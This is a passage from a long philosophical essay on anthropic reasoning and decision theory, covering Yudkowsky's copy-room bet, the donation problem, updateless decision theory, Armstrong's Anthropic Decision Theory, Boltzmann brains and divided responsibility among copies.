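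The best explanation in the thread concerns an imaginary member of the group called Charlie, who argues at the planning meeting that they should all say yea. Charlie thinks his choice of policy matters only when he is a decider, but the policy also applies when the organiser passes him over, and yea is then worth $190. The contributor traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the word "decider", since everyone at the meeting helps to decide what happens in all the branches. Another reader was willing to call this a solution. It does answer Charlie at the meeting, but it is less convincing an hour later, when he is in his room and knows that the organiser has chosen him. He can agree that yea would have been worth $190 if he had been passed over, and still ask why he should give any weight to a case that he has ruled out.

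Another comparison was with two friends who have agreed to meet at a pizzeria. On the way, one of them spots a better pizzeria but goes to the agreed one anyway, because eating together matters more. This shows that a good coordinator sometimes ignores private information, but it doesn't reproduce the reversal. The friend's present estimates favor keeping to the plan, whereas the decider's favor everyone breaking it, if she treats the answers as linked.

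Two more proposals from the thread are responses to Yudkowsky's whole argument and need separate treatment. One is that a decider on tails has only a ninth of the responsibility, and the other is that the deciders learn nothing as a group.

Some contributors doubted that Psy-Kosh had removed self-locating evidence. One wrote that, for an agent in decision theory, "being told you are not the decider is equivalent to dying", since agents who make no decisions don't exist as far as the theory is concerned. But if the organiser asks the non-deciders to choose between tea and coffee, they have a decision to make and so exist even by this standard, while the $910, the $190 and the $550 are all unchanged. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the absence of the people who were passed over. Another contributor came closer by suggesting that the puzzles people call anthropic were never really about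 consciousness or existence. On this view, they are confusing because a decision procedure has to find the other procedures whose choices are correlated with its own.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Psy-Kosh concluded that if Yudkowsky's argument works against updating on self-locating evidence, it also works against Bayesian updating in general. A group that expects its members to accept a bad bet after drawing green marbles has as much reason to stop them from updating on the marbles as Yudkowsky's agent has to stop its copies from updating on the walls. If wanting to prevent an update shows that the update is wrong, people who draw green marbles should still be 50% confident that the bucket is mostly green.

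Staying at 50% after drawing a green marble can't be right. Neal says that anyone who refuses to make this update is "abandoning the whole apparatus of probability theory developed over the last 250 years". They would also pass up good bets. If a stranger offered everyone with a green marble a private bet at even odds that the bucket was mostly green, someone who had stayed at 50% would see no reason to take it, although over many rounds nine in ten of those who took it would win. At least one of Yudkowsky's other premises must therefore be false, but this example doesn't show whether it is the one about linked answers, choice by expected value, the authority of the earlier view or the step from self-modification to belief.

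A defender of the argument could reply that copies differ from people with marbles. Each of the twenty people had a prior probability of drawing green. Before the copying there was only one agent, and it is less clear that "I will wake up in a green room" had a single probability for it to update. This difference is real, and someone who rejects the update in the rooms can appeal to it, but that appeal doesn't depend on the bet. Someone who accepts the 90% for marbles still has to deal with the reversal there without rejecting the update, and whatever works for the marbles will probably work for the rooms too. If so, the reversal itself is not a reason to reject the update in the rooms.

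Copying does give a reason to treat the answers as linked. Neal objects that Yudkowsky treats the people with green balls as one person making one decision, when real people with the same information often choose differently. Without the link, the reversal among ten ordinary people is much less certain. But it is coherent to suppose that ten people have trained together for years and are sure to reach the same answer by the same argument. One such case is enough to show that a reversal doesn't imply a mistaken credence, because the update in that case is beyond dispute.

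### Other problems with shared control

The reversal may instead point to a wider class of problems, in which several people share an aim but have different evidence, and the outcome depends on more than one of them. *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes a problem of this kind without copying. Three players share their winnings. Each gets a black or white hat in the dark, with an even and independent chance of either colour, so the probability that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4. When the lights go on, each player sees only the other two hats. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and any player who does lowers that probability to 1/2.

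A bookie exploits this. Before the lights go on, she charges the group $3 for a bet that pays $4 if the hats are mixed. Afterwards she offers to buy the same bet back from one player for $2. Each price looks fair to a player who accepts it, but the bookie makes $1 whether or not the hats are mixed.

Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that a player who sees two matching hats should refuse to sell, although her credence of 1/2 is correct. Suppose that every player in her position volunteers. If the hats are mixed, she is the only volunteer, so the bookie is sure to deal with her and she loses $2 for the group. If they all match, there are three volunteers, and the bookie picks her only a third of the time. Schwarz (2013), in a reply also called *The puzzle of the hats*, agrees that she should refuse but thinks the bet is misdescribed. What she really has is an offer to sell if the bookie picks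 her, and that is worth

(1/2 × −$2) + (1/6 × $2) = −$0.67.

A commenter on his post compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

With the hats, no player can predict that her own credence will fall, but everyone can predict that somebody's will. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on hats*, say that situations like this violate what they call the Group-Reflection Principle. In the donation problem, too, none of the ten people can predict her own credence in tails. But they can all predict that whoever decides will be 90% confident of it, because the organiser's rules always give the decision to people whose evidence points towards tails.

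Schwarz's correction applies to the donation problem if the organiser changes the rules and follows the answer of one decider picked at random. A sole decider is then certain to be picked, while each of nine deciders has a 1/9 chance. Given that her answer is the one that counts, the odds of tails to heads are (9/10 × 1/9) to (1/10 × 1), which is even. Yea is worth $550 to her again, and she keeps to the plan. Under the original rule of unanimity, the organiser doesn't pick a decider, so she has no further fact to update on.

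Voting is the most familiar case of shared control. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition whose members search a rainforest separately for okapis, which are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else. They then vote on whether okapis live there, and a majority yes vote funds a valuable study. The vote of a member who saw nothing matters only if the others are evenly split, and if they are voting honestly, that means many of them think they saw an okapi. She may therefore serve the group better by voting yes, even though seeing nothing was some evidence against okapis and she was right to lower her credence. But if everyone reasons this way, they will all vote yes even in a forest without okapis, so the best policy is for those who saw nothing to vote yes only some of the time. Jury votes have the same structure.

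The expedition member can work out what to do by asking when her vote would make a difference. That question doesn't help a decider who treats all the answers as linked, because the link means her answer always makes the difference. Her figure of $910 for yea is correct, but it still conflicts with the plan she helped make, which was to say nay.

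## Choosing a policy and leaving the probabilities alone

The deciders and the copies in green rooms break their plans because they choose again after seeing their evidence. An agent that chose once, beforehand, and then carried out its choice would have no later judgement to conflict with the first. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed choosing this way shortly before Yudkowsky published his bet. The approach became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

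### The procedure

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input containing all of the AI's memories and sense data, and returns an output. Anything that runs S on the same input gets the same output, whether it is the AI itself, a copy in another room or a simulation on someone else's computer. So for each output it might return, S works out how every possible world would go if S returned it. It weights the results by the probabilities it started with and returns the output with the highest total. It never rules out a world or raises the probabilities of those that remain.

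Dai's first version chooses only its answer to the input that has arrived and guesses its answers to other inputs. *Understanding Trust*, by Abram Demski and two colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. You press a red or a green button. Someone then erases your memory of doing so and tells you that this is your second turn, and you press again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If you think you probably press red on the other turn, your best choice is red on this one too, so you may end up with $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose all its answers together.

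McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the corrected version as an algorithm. Before any input arrives, the agent lists every policy f, meaning every way of assigning outputs to inputs, and gives each one a score:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E ranges over possible histories, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the policy with the highest score. When an input arrives, it does what that policy prescribes, with no further calculation.

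This method is simple to apply to the room bet because the copies in red rooms have no say, so policies differ only in their answer for green. Under the original probabilities, answering yes has an expected value of −$20 and answering no has an expected value of zero, so the agent chooses no. A copy that wakes up in a green room follows this policy and refuses the bet, and it can do so while still believing that heads is 90% likely.

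An updateless agent ignores very little of its evidence, even though it leaves its probabilities alone. When you are the only one choosing, what you do after seeing heads makes no difference in the worlds where the coin landed tails. Those worlds add the same amount to the score of every option, so you choose as if you had ruled them out. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white. Before each ball leaves the urn, an AI has to state the probability that the ball will be red. The AI wants the best average score for accuracy over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball it gives the same answer as a Bayesian, 4/9.

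When the agent is in a green room, the tails world stays in the comparison because it also contains copies that see green. *Understanding Trust* explains that, in general, UDT acts as if it had updated on an observation whenever its response to that observation hardly affects what happens in the other branches.

UDT also allows agents to use what they learn. Yudkowsky's coin is a digit of pi, so suppose that each copy in a green room has time to calculate the digit before it answers. "Calculate, then say yes only if the coin is heads" is then an available policy. It wins $12 on heads and loses nothing on tails, so it is worth +$6 beforehand, and an updateless agent adopts it. The copies refuse the original bet because wall colour is too weak a guide to the coin when only copies in green rooms can vote.

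### A harder case

Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, asks more of the updateless agent. In Dai's version, Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth

(1/2 × −$100) + (1/2 × $10,000) = $4,950.

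When the coin lands heads, Omega asks for $100. An agent that updates knows it can no longer win the $10,000 and keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays.

A copy in a green room still gives tails a probability of 10%, so by refusing the bet it protects people who may exist. Someone who pays Omega is acting for the sake of an outcome that they know didn't happen. Both choices are defended on the grounds that agents who follow the policy do better on average. This is true of paying Omega because its prediction on tails depends on the same algorithm that decides what to do on heads. Many people who would refuse the room bet still find it hard to accept that they should pay Omega. They could adopt the updateless answer only where the other outcomes are still possible, but they would need a separate reason for that limit, because the argument from the best policy doesn't provide one.

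### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky objected that agents that update would want to rewrite themselves. *Understanding Trust* proves that an agent following the corrected version of UDT would not. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Punishing agents for walking east is fair in this sense, since they can walk another way, but punishing them for running on one type of processor is not.

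Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but involves no modification. For example, instead of rewriting yourself on Monday so that you will refuse a bet on Tuesday, you could pretend to rewrite yourself and refuse on Tuesday anyway. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so an agent that can choose any policy never gains by modifying itself. In the rooms, an updateless agent would pay nothing to bind its copies, because they already refuse the bet.

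Demski and his colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self to work anything out. Real agents can't plan for every situation in advance, so a useful result has to cover an agent that relies on its later self without knowing what that self will do. To get such a result, they return to Dai's first version, which chooses one answer at a time. One of their theorems assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a bad pattern like the two red buttons, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

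A further theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. The agent knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, but not which action the rule will select. Under these assumptions, the agent still never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the conditions are severe. Each modification may change only one entry in the policy and may not trigger others. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew it, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The paper presents its theorems as mathematical sketches.

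These theorems support updateless choice, since an agent that expects to be copied has a reason to want a procedure it won't later regret. But they don't show that the procedure is a good one. Even an agent that starts with absurd probabilities has no wish to change, because it judges every change by those same probabilities.

### Armstrong's three principles

Armstrong reaches the same answers by a different method. His Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) uses the agreed probabilities for the coin toss, the agents' values, the fact that the copies are identical, and ordinary decision theory for ordinary problems. It doesn't use any credence a copy forms about the coin after waking. He justifies its answers for identical copies with three principles, starting with the one he finds most intuitive.

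Anthropic diachronic consistency is the principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy will have forgotten the commitment or will want different things. Sleeping Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to decisions for both Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit herself to a decision for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget.

A plan made in advance can't guide copies that never had an earlier self. In Bostrom's Incubator, nobody existed to make a plan before the machine ran. Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details covers this case. Under this principle, identical agents should decide alike in any two problems with the same choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems arose. Suppose that in a second version of the Incubator, a single person fell asleep and the machine made the same people from her. She would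 have had a best plan, and since nothing else is different, the people in the first version should follow it too.

Armstrong supports this principle with another case of forgetting. Suppose Beauty has lost all her memories from before Monday but keeps her knowledge, her values and her way of making decisions. Someone offers to sell her the memories back just long enough for her to decide on a bet. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay anything, because nothing she would remember bears on the bet. This is persuasive if a plan matters because of the reasons behind it. Someone who thinks that only an actual earlier self has any authority will reject the principle, because they think the missing Sunday is decisive.

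Identical copies that face the same choice must give the same answer, so nobody needs to consider outcomes in which one buys and another refuses. Armstrong calls such decisions linked. Selfish agents need the principle of irrelevant inside details, under which they should choose alike in any two situations that allow the same linked decisions and give each agent the same payoffs from them. A follower of causal decision theory may object that this tacitly assumes evidential decision theory. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want everyone else, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can think of it as a deal that benefits them all.

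### The price of a coupon

To show what these principles imply, Armstrong asks what is the most Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She can buy one each time she wakes. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so if she buys at all, she buys one coupon on heads and two on tails.

Suppose first that Beauty is devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, and that all her winnings go to it. At a price of x pounds, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. On Sunday the policy of buying is worth

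1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. An altruist who wants the greatest total welfare arrives at the same price, since two winners on tails add twice as much welfare as one.

An altruist who cares about average welfare does not. If she counts the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two people, the average gain on tails is only 1 − x, however many of them collect it. Buying is then worth

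1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

so she stops buying at £1/2.

Selfish agents are more difficult because it isn't obvious whose future a selfish person cares about. Armstrong names two otherwise identical people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands tails, both exist. If it lands heads, only one does, and each is equally likely to be that one. The probabilities are therefore 1/4 for Beauty alone, 1/4 for Snow White alone and 1/2 for both.

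A physically selfish Beauty cares only about what happens to her own body. She has nothing at stake in the world where Snow White exists alone, so buying is worth

−x/4 + 0 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − 3x/4,

and she buys below £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. On heads she values the sole survivor whichever body it has, while on tails she values only herself. For her, buying is worth

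−x/4 − x/4 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − x,

and she buys below £1/2.

| What the agent values | Worth of buying at price x | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or total welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Only her own body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, or whoever exists on heads | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

The agents have the same evidence and the same prior, and every calculation used a probability of 1/2 for the coin. They disagree about the price because they want different things for one another. An onlooker who knew the prices but not the agents' values would wrongly conclude that those who pay up to £2/3 are thirders and those who stop at £1/2 are halfers.

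A well-known oddity of SSA also turns up here as an oddity of caring about averages. Suppose that Beauty averages over the copies and also over Ω other people, who are there however the coin lands. The gain on tails is now 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) and the loss on heads is x/(1 + Ω), which makes her highest price

2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

With no outsiders this is 1/2. With one it is 4/7, with ten it is about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. SSA behaves in the same way when outsiders join the reference class, and people often object that nothing settles who belongs in that class. In Armstrong's version, the result depends instead on whom Beauty cares about, which she might be able to answer.

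These differences mostly vanish in Yudkowsky's rooms. Twenty people exist on both heads and tails, so the bet is worth −$20 to an altruist who adds everyone's payoffs and −$1 to one who averages them, and both want the copies to refuse. The two altruists disagree about the coupon only because the coin there determines how many people exist, and SIA and SSA differ only under that same condition.

### Agents that are not identical

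The principles cover copies that are certain to decide alike. To handle other cases, Armstrong defines a linking as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because identical agents who both believed it would reason from it in the same way and reach the same decision. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the original probabilities.

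Suppose that the two Beauties each have an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay an extra 5p for it. They are no longer sure to be identical, but they can still both believe that they will make the same decision at any price below £2/3 or above about 72p, and if they believe this, it will be true. Between those prices, they can't assume that they will agree. An altruist and an egoist can't link their decisions at all, because they would want different things even if they both accepted the link.

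Armstrong claims only that agents who follow ADT can make certain gains, not that rationality requires them to follow it. If two different agents could cooperate in several ways, each may prefer the one that gives it the larger share, and ADT doesn't specify how to divide the gains. This problem doesn't arise in the room bet, because the copies are identical and want the same thing.

The theory makes two old puzzles less troubling. One is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, in which physicists don't know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them not to bother with an experiment, because he is almost certain to be in the larger universe. Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe has one such philosopher and the larger one has a trillion trillion. If the philosopher is selfish in the psychological sense, he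 should bet only at even odds. If he wants the greatest total welfare, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, but this is now much less strange, because a correct bet in the larger universe pays off a trillion trillion times, to people he cares about.

According to the Doomsday argument, which assumes SSA, humanity will probably die out soon, because we would be less likely to find ourselves this early in a long history. Armstrong turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same probability. Suppose that probability is 1/2, and there will be 1,000 billion humans if we survive and 100 billion if we don't. An altruist who cares about the average benefit per person values the unrelated coupon at five and a half times the survival coupon, because in half the cases where it pays out, there are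 fewer people to share the pound. She therefore bets as if she expected humanity to die out soon, even though she gives survival the same probability as the other event.

### Whether anthropic probability makes sense at all

Armstrong goes further and concludes from this that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. The usual ways of defining it all leave open whether to count wakings or experiments. If Beauty repeats the experiment many times and guesses tails at every waking, she is right at two wakings in three but in only half the experiments, and defining probability as long-run frequency doesn't settle which to count. A well-calibrated Bayesian faces the same question. Intuition is no better guide, since our ancestors never had to cope with duplication.

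*Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* also gives a paradox for each of the main rules. In the one for SIA, you know that a coin has just landed. If it was tails, the experimenter duplicates you at once, and if it was heads, he does so a minute later. During that minute there are two people you might be on tails and one on heads, so SIA makes tails twice as likely as heads. When the minute is up, the odds return to even, as you could have predicted, although nobody has told you anything about the coin.

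Under full non-indexical conditioning, you ask how likely it is that someone with exactly your experiences exists, without counting people. Suppose a coin toss produces few copies of you on heads and many on tails, and each copy then has random experiences. At first the copies have hardly diverged, so someone just like you exists in both cases and the odds are even. As the minutes pass, your experiences become so particular that a small group of copies is unlikely to include anyone who has had them. The odds therefore shift towards tails, as you knew from the start they would.

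Under SSA, you can change the probability of a past event by what you do now. Suppose the experimenter made one copy if a coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails, and you know that you were the last one made. You had a one in ten chance of being last if there were ten copies, but were certain to be last if there was only one, so SSA gives odds of ten to one in favour of heads. Now suppose you can pull a lever that creates nine more copies if the coin landed heads and does nothing otherwise. If you pull it, you will be one particular member of a group of ten in either case, so the odds become even.

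Readers objected to all three. The lever works only if the reference class includes copies that don't yet exist, and someone who counts only the original batch gets the same odds before and after. Against the SIA case, one reader argued that you lose information during the minute. At the start you know you aren't a duplicate made later, and afterwards you don't, so you should expect your credence to change. Armstrong answered that the duplicates remember everything the original knew and can put themselves in its place. The reader replied that a duplicate can't be sure it ever had an earlier place to return to.

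The same reader offered a comparison in which the experimenter kills you on heads and spares you on tails. You give tails a probability of 1/2 now, and you know that anyone tomorrow who remembers being you will give it a probability of 1. Nobody finds this paradoxical, although the objection to SIA was that it lets you predict how your credence will change. Ordinary conditioning keeps your expected credence constant because exactly one of you remains in each possibility, and killing and copying both violate that condition.

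Armstrong's examples show that no rule for counting observers keeps every property that makes ordinary credences well behaved. This is a good reason to avoid basing a decision on such a rule if there is another way to decide. It is a weaker reason to deny that self-locating credences exist, especially since one commenter thought all three paradoxes were mild enough to accept.

### Boltzmann brains

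If anthropic updates are a mistake, it is hard to say why you shouldn't believe you are a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance. This worry kept at least one commenter on *Forcing Anthropics* from adopting a view like UDT earlier.

Yudkowsky leads up to the problem with a thought experiment in which a billion and one copies of you wake up in separate rooms. If a certain digit of pi is 1, one room is red and the rest are green. If the digit is 0, one room is green and the rest are red. You wake up in a red room. Most people would say that the digit is almost certainly 0, because you would be very unlikely to find yourself in a red room if it were 1. Someone who rejects anthropic updates would still give 0 a probability of 50%, since at least one copy was going to see red walls whatever the digit was.

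Now compare two theories of the universe. On one, some law made the early universe orderly, and most brains belong to creatures that evolved. On the other, the universe is a vast chaos in which every arrangement of matter eventually turns up by chance. Chance produces a single brain far more easily than a galaxy, so on this theory nearly all brains are momentary accidents, and nearly all of those experience something like static on a television screen. Even so, the chaos is sure to contain a brain with exactly your orderly experience. Someone who did not count the red walls as evidence therefore cannot consistently use the natural argument against the chaotic theory, which is that their orderly experience would be an incredible coincidence if the theory were true.

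The chaotic theory is also the simpler one, which makes the problem worse. A believer in it expects the world to dissolve in the next instant. When it doesn't, she keeps her belief, since some brain was bound to have the experience of seeing the world continue. Yudkowsky points out that this amounts to giving up science, though it is not quite a contradiction, and he refuses to accept it.

The argument is a serious problem for anyone who replaces the copy's 90% with 50% and then chooses by that credence, counting only their own stake. It has less force against an updateless agent. Suppose the experimenter offers every copy in a red room a private $1 bet at even odds that the digit is 0. The policy of accepting wins a billion dollars if the digit is 0 and loses one dollar if it is 1, so by the original probabilities it is worth almost $500 million. An updateless agent that adds up its copies'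 winnings would accept even if each copy had to risk nearly a billion times what it could win, just as someone nearly certain that the digit is 0 would.

The same reasoning lets the agent ignore the chaotic theory when it chooses a policy. A momentary brain can't build a bridge or plant a crop, so a policy of trusting science makes almost no difference if the chaotic theory is true. Because the policy has good results if the orderly theory is true, it is the better choice for almost any starting probabilities.

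But "next to no difference" depends on the agent's values, as the price of the coupon did. Suppose the universe contains one ordinary person with exactly your experience and N momentary duplicates. You can spend the next second enjoying your coffee, which is worth e to anyone who does it, or starting some useful work, which is worth b but only to the ordinary person. If you care about total welfare, the policy of enjoying the coffee is worth (N + 1)e, which exceeds b for a large enough N. A paperclip maximiser would still do its work. So an updateless altruist who takes these cosmologies seriously may have to choose momentary enjoyment over useful work, even though it never updated.

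Agents that do update also have trouble with the duplicates. Counting observers helps them reject a theory on which orderly experiences are rare, but not one on which orderly observers are common and momentary duplicates of them are even more common. Some cosmologists take theories of the second kind seriously. If you count everyone who shares your experience, you seem to have strong reason to think you are one of the duplicates. According to Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, it seems unstable to end up confident of this, because you would then have to regard your evidence for the cosmology as random noise, but it also seems unstable to end up confident of the opposite. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, offer a Bayesian argument that your evidence may confirm that you have vast numbers of such duplicates without confirming that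 you are one. If they are right, the duplicates are not a problem for either side. Boltzmann brains are still a problem for agents that simply refuse to update, but they are a poor reason to prefer SIA.

### Trusting the probabilities you started with

An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy, so the quality of the prior matters a great deal. In the room bet this isn't a problem, because everyone agrees on 1/2. *Understanding Trust* raises a concern about agents with limited computing power, whose first opinions about mathematics may be close to arbitrary because they haven't had time to think. It would be foolish to bind such an agent permanently to its initial beliefs.

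The paper uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to illustrate a preferable alternative. Omega's coin is biased to an unknown degree, with every degree equally likely, and you watch some practice tosses first. On heads Omega asks for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, the best policy is to use those tosses to estimate p, the probability of heads, and pay if 100(1 − p) > 10p, or p < 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would have done after every possible run of practice tosses, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. In the first case, a bad initial guess about the coin does no harm, because the best policy includes learning from the tosses. Demski and his colleagues want an agent to treat its uncertainty about mathematics in this way too, but they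 don't yet know how to achieve it, partly because it's unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, doubts that any neat solution exists. He describes a trade-off between learning and staying loyal to one's other possible selves. Suppose counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. An agent should pay when Omega asks if its prior dates from before it calculated the digit, but not if it calculated the digit long ago and counts it as part of its prior. The prior has to stop changing at some point, and Soto finds nothing in the theory that determines when. He argues that the agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on all the facts, and the agent would already have given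 up the loyalty it hoped to protect.

Soto thinks the danger is greatest when several updateless agents meet. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or give way, and the worst result for both comes when neither gives way. A player who has committed to aggression can bully one who waits to see what the other does. Each therefore has a motive to commit early, before learning something that would make it back down, but if both do so, they get the worst result. Soto concludes in his essay that superintelligent AI systems are unlikely to avoid such conflicts by being updateless, since their priors might differ and might be poor when they committed.

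Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness, as he understands it, doesn't make an agent afraid of information. The agent can learn whatever it likes, because knowing a fact doesn't oblige it to abandon its plan. This is true of the copies that calculate the digit of pi, who gain $6 on average by doing so. But it doesn't fully answer Soto, whose player might commit to a disastrous plan because its prior about the opponent was wrong, then carry it out even after learning the truth. Other researchers have suggested commitments that an agent may revise when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Soto considers these sensible ways to manage the trade-off but doesn't think they eliminate it.

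This objection gives the copies no reason to accept the room bet, since they know the rules and the odds and have overlooked nothing. It is an objection to adopting updateless choice as a general rule for life, and someone could take it seriously and still refuse this bet because of a plan made an hour ago.

### What the copies should believe

Some people object more simply that UDT avoids the question of how likely heads is and only gives advice about betting. On this view, it replaces a question about probability with a question about values, and the new question can be just as hard. For example, an updateless agent may need to know whether the universe is better for containing an extra copy of the agent with a slightly inferior bar of chocolate. Most people have much less idea about that than about how much they want a bar of chocolate themselves.

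You can see both the power of the approach and its limits by asking an updateless agent for a probability and rewarding it for accuracy. Suppose that every copy in a green room states a probability p for heads and receives a score of log p if the coin was heads and log(1 − p) if it was tails. If the agent wants the highest total score, it maximises

1/2 × 18 log p + 1/2 × 2 log(1 − p),

and the best answer is 0.9. If it wants the highest average score among the green copies in each run, it maximises

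1/2 × log p + 1/2 × log(1 − p),

and the best answer is 0.5. Armstrong would say that this is all there is to know, and that the two numbers answer two different questions about what you want. A critic will feel that the coin landed one way or the other, and that a copy's evidence about it ought not to depend on how somebody adds up the scores.

The people who drew marbles are a strong example for the critic. The same two ways of scoring would give them the same two answers, yet everyone agrees that a person with a green marble should be 90% confident. In that case there is a fact about what to believe, and the updateless calculation doesn't reveal it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accordingly separates the question of how likely heads is, given what you have seen, from the question of what to maximise, given your beliefs. An updateless agent can accept this separation without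 acting differently.

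## Keeping the update and counting one's own influence correctly

A copy in a green room can choose by expected value, keep its credence in heads at 90%, and still refuse Yudkowsky's bet if the expected gain of $5.60 is miscalculated. The calculation attributes the bet's whole effect to that one copy, a gain of $12 on heads or a loss of $52 on tails. But on heads the bet depends equally on the agreement of seventeen other copies, and each of them takes credit for the same $12.

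### Dividing the responsibility

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky, in conversation, that each copy should claim only its share. On heads, eighteen copies make the decision, so each is 1/18 responsible for the result. On tails, two copies make it, so each is half responsible. Saying yes to the paperclip bet is then worth

(9/10 × 1/18 × 1) − (1/10 × 1/2 × 3) = −0.1 paperclips,

and saying yes to the dollar bet is worth

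(9/10 × 1/18 × $12) − (1/10 × 1/2 × $52) = −$2.

The copy refuses both. Shares of one to nine cancel its odds of nine to one in favour of heads, so heads and tails count equally, as they did before the toss.

This works for any joint bet. Updating multiplies the weight of heads by eighteen and the weight of tails by two, because those are the numbers of green copies. Dividing the responsibility takes the same two factors out again. What remains is the ex ante value divided by the average number of green copies, which is ten, so −$20 becomes −$2 and −1 paperclip becomes −0.1. Dividing by ten never turns a loss into a gain, so the copy always agrees with its earlier self. (The ten people with the donation would get a fifth of their planned figures, $110 for yea and $140 for nay, because there are five deciders on average.)

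One rationale for the shares comes from the random pick that brought a decider's odds in the donation problem back to even. If the experimenter follows the answer of one green copy picked at random, a copy's odds of heads to tails, given that its answer is the one that counts, are (9 × 1/18) to (1 × 1/2). These are also even, so the copy refuses. Copies that are sure to answer alike get the same results under this rule as under unanimity, so it would be odd for a copy to refuse under one and accept under the other. Shares of responsibility avoid this by adjusting the stakes as much as being picked would have adjusted the credence.

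Yudkowsky admits his first reaction to the idea was "Ewwww", and others have called it ad hoc. One critic saw no reason why responsibility should matter at all, since decision theory is about achieving your goals, not avoiding blame for failing. A paperclip maximiser, for example, wants paperclips and has no separate interest in how much credit it deserves.

A defender of the idea replied with the case of ten people who must vote unanimously for a policy that benefits them all. Each could think that their vote made the whole difference, or only a tenth of it. If a new rule made each yes vote put a tenth of the policy into effect, that would seem to change nothing as long as everyone votes alike. In the discussion of *SUDT*, a proposal for a simple updateless decision theory, a commenter takes the same view of a related case and gives each agent 1/1000 of the responsibility, "instead of pretending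 that you somehow make the decision by yourself".

These replies show that dividing credit for an outcome is a sensible way to assign credit within a group, but not that an individual must do it. If the decision requires unanimity and seventeen others are certain to say yes, an eighteenth yes makes the whole difference. Someone who divides that difference by eighteen gets an answer that matches the plan, but hasn't explained why the ordinary way of crediting effects fails here.

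#### Whom to divide by

Dividing by the wrong number is also easy. The same defender claimed that SIA with divided responsibility always leads to the same decisions as SSA with total responsibility, and the critic offered a counterexample. Two fair coins determine how many Sleeping Beauties there are. If both land heads, there is one in each of three rooms. Each of the other three results produces a single Beauty, in a different room for each result. Every room has a sign that truthfully says "This is not Room X", where X is one of the other two rooms, picked at random. Each Beauty chooses between two coupons that pay her favourite charity only if all existing Beauties choose the same one. Coupon A pays $12 on two heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 on two heads and $2.40 otherwise.

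Under SIA, three of the six people a Beauty might be are in the two-heads world, and her sign doesn't change the proportion, so she gives two heads a probability of 1/2. With responsibility divided by three in that world, the coupons are worth

A: 1/2 × 1/3 × $12 = $2.00

B: (1/2 × 1/3 × $6) + (1/2 × $2.40) = $2.20.

She chooses B. The critic then reasoned that, under SSA, a sign reading "This is not Room 3" rules out the result that puts the only Beauty in Room 3. Three equally likely results remain, so the probability of two heads is 1/3. With total responsibility, A is worth $4.00 and B is worth $3.60, so she chooses A.

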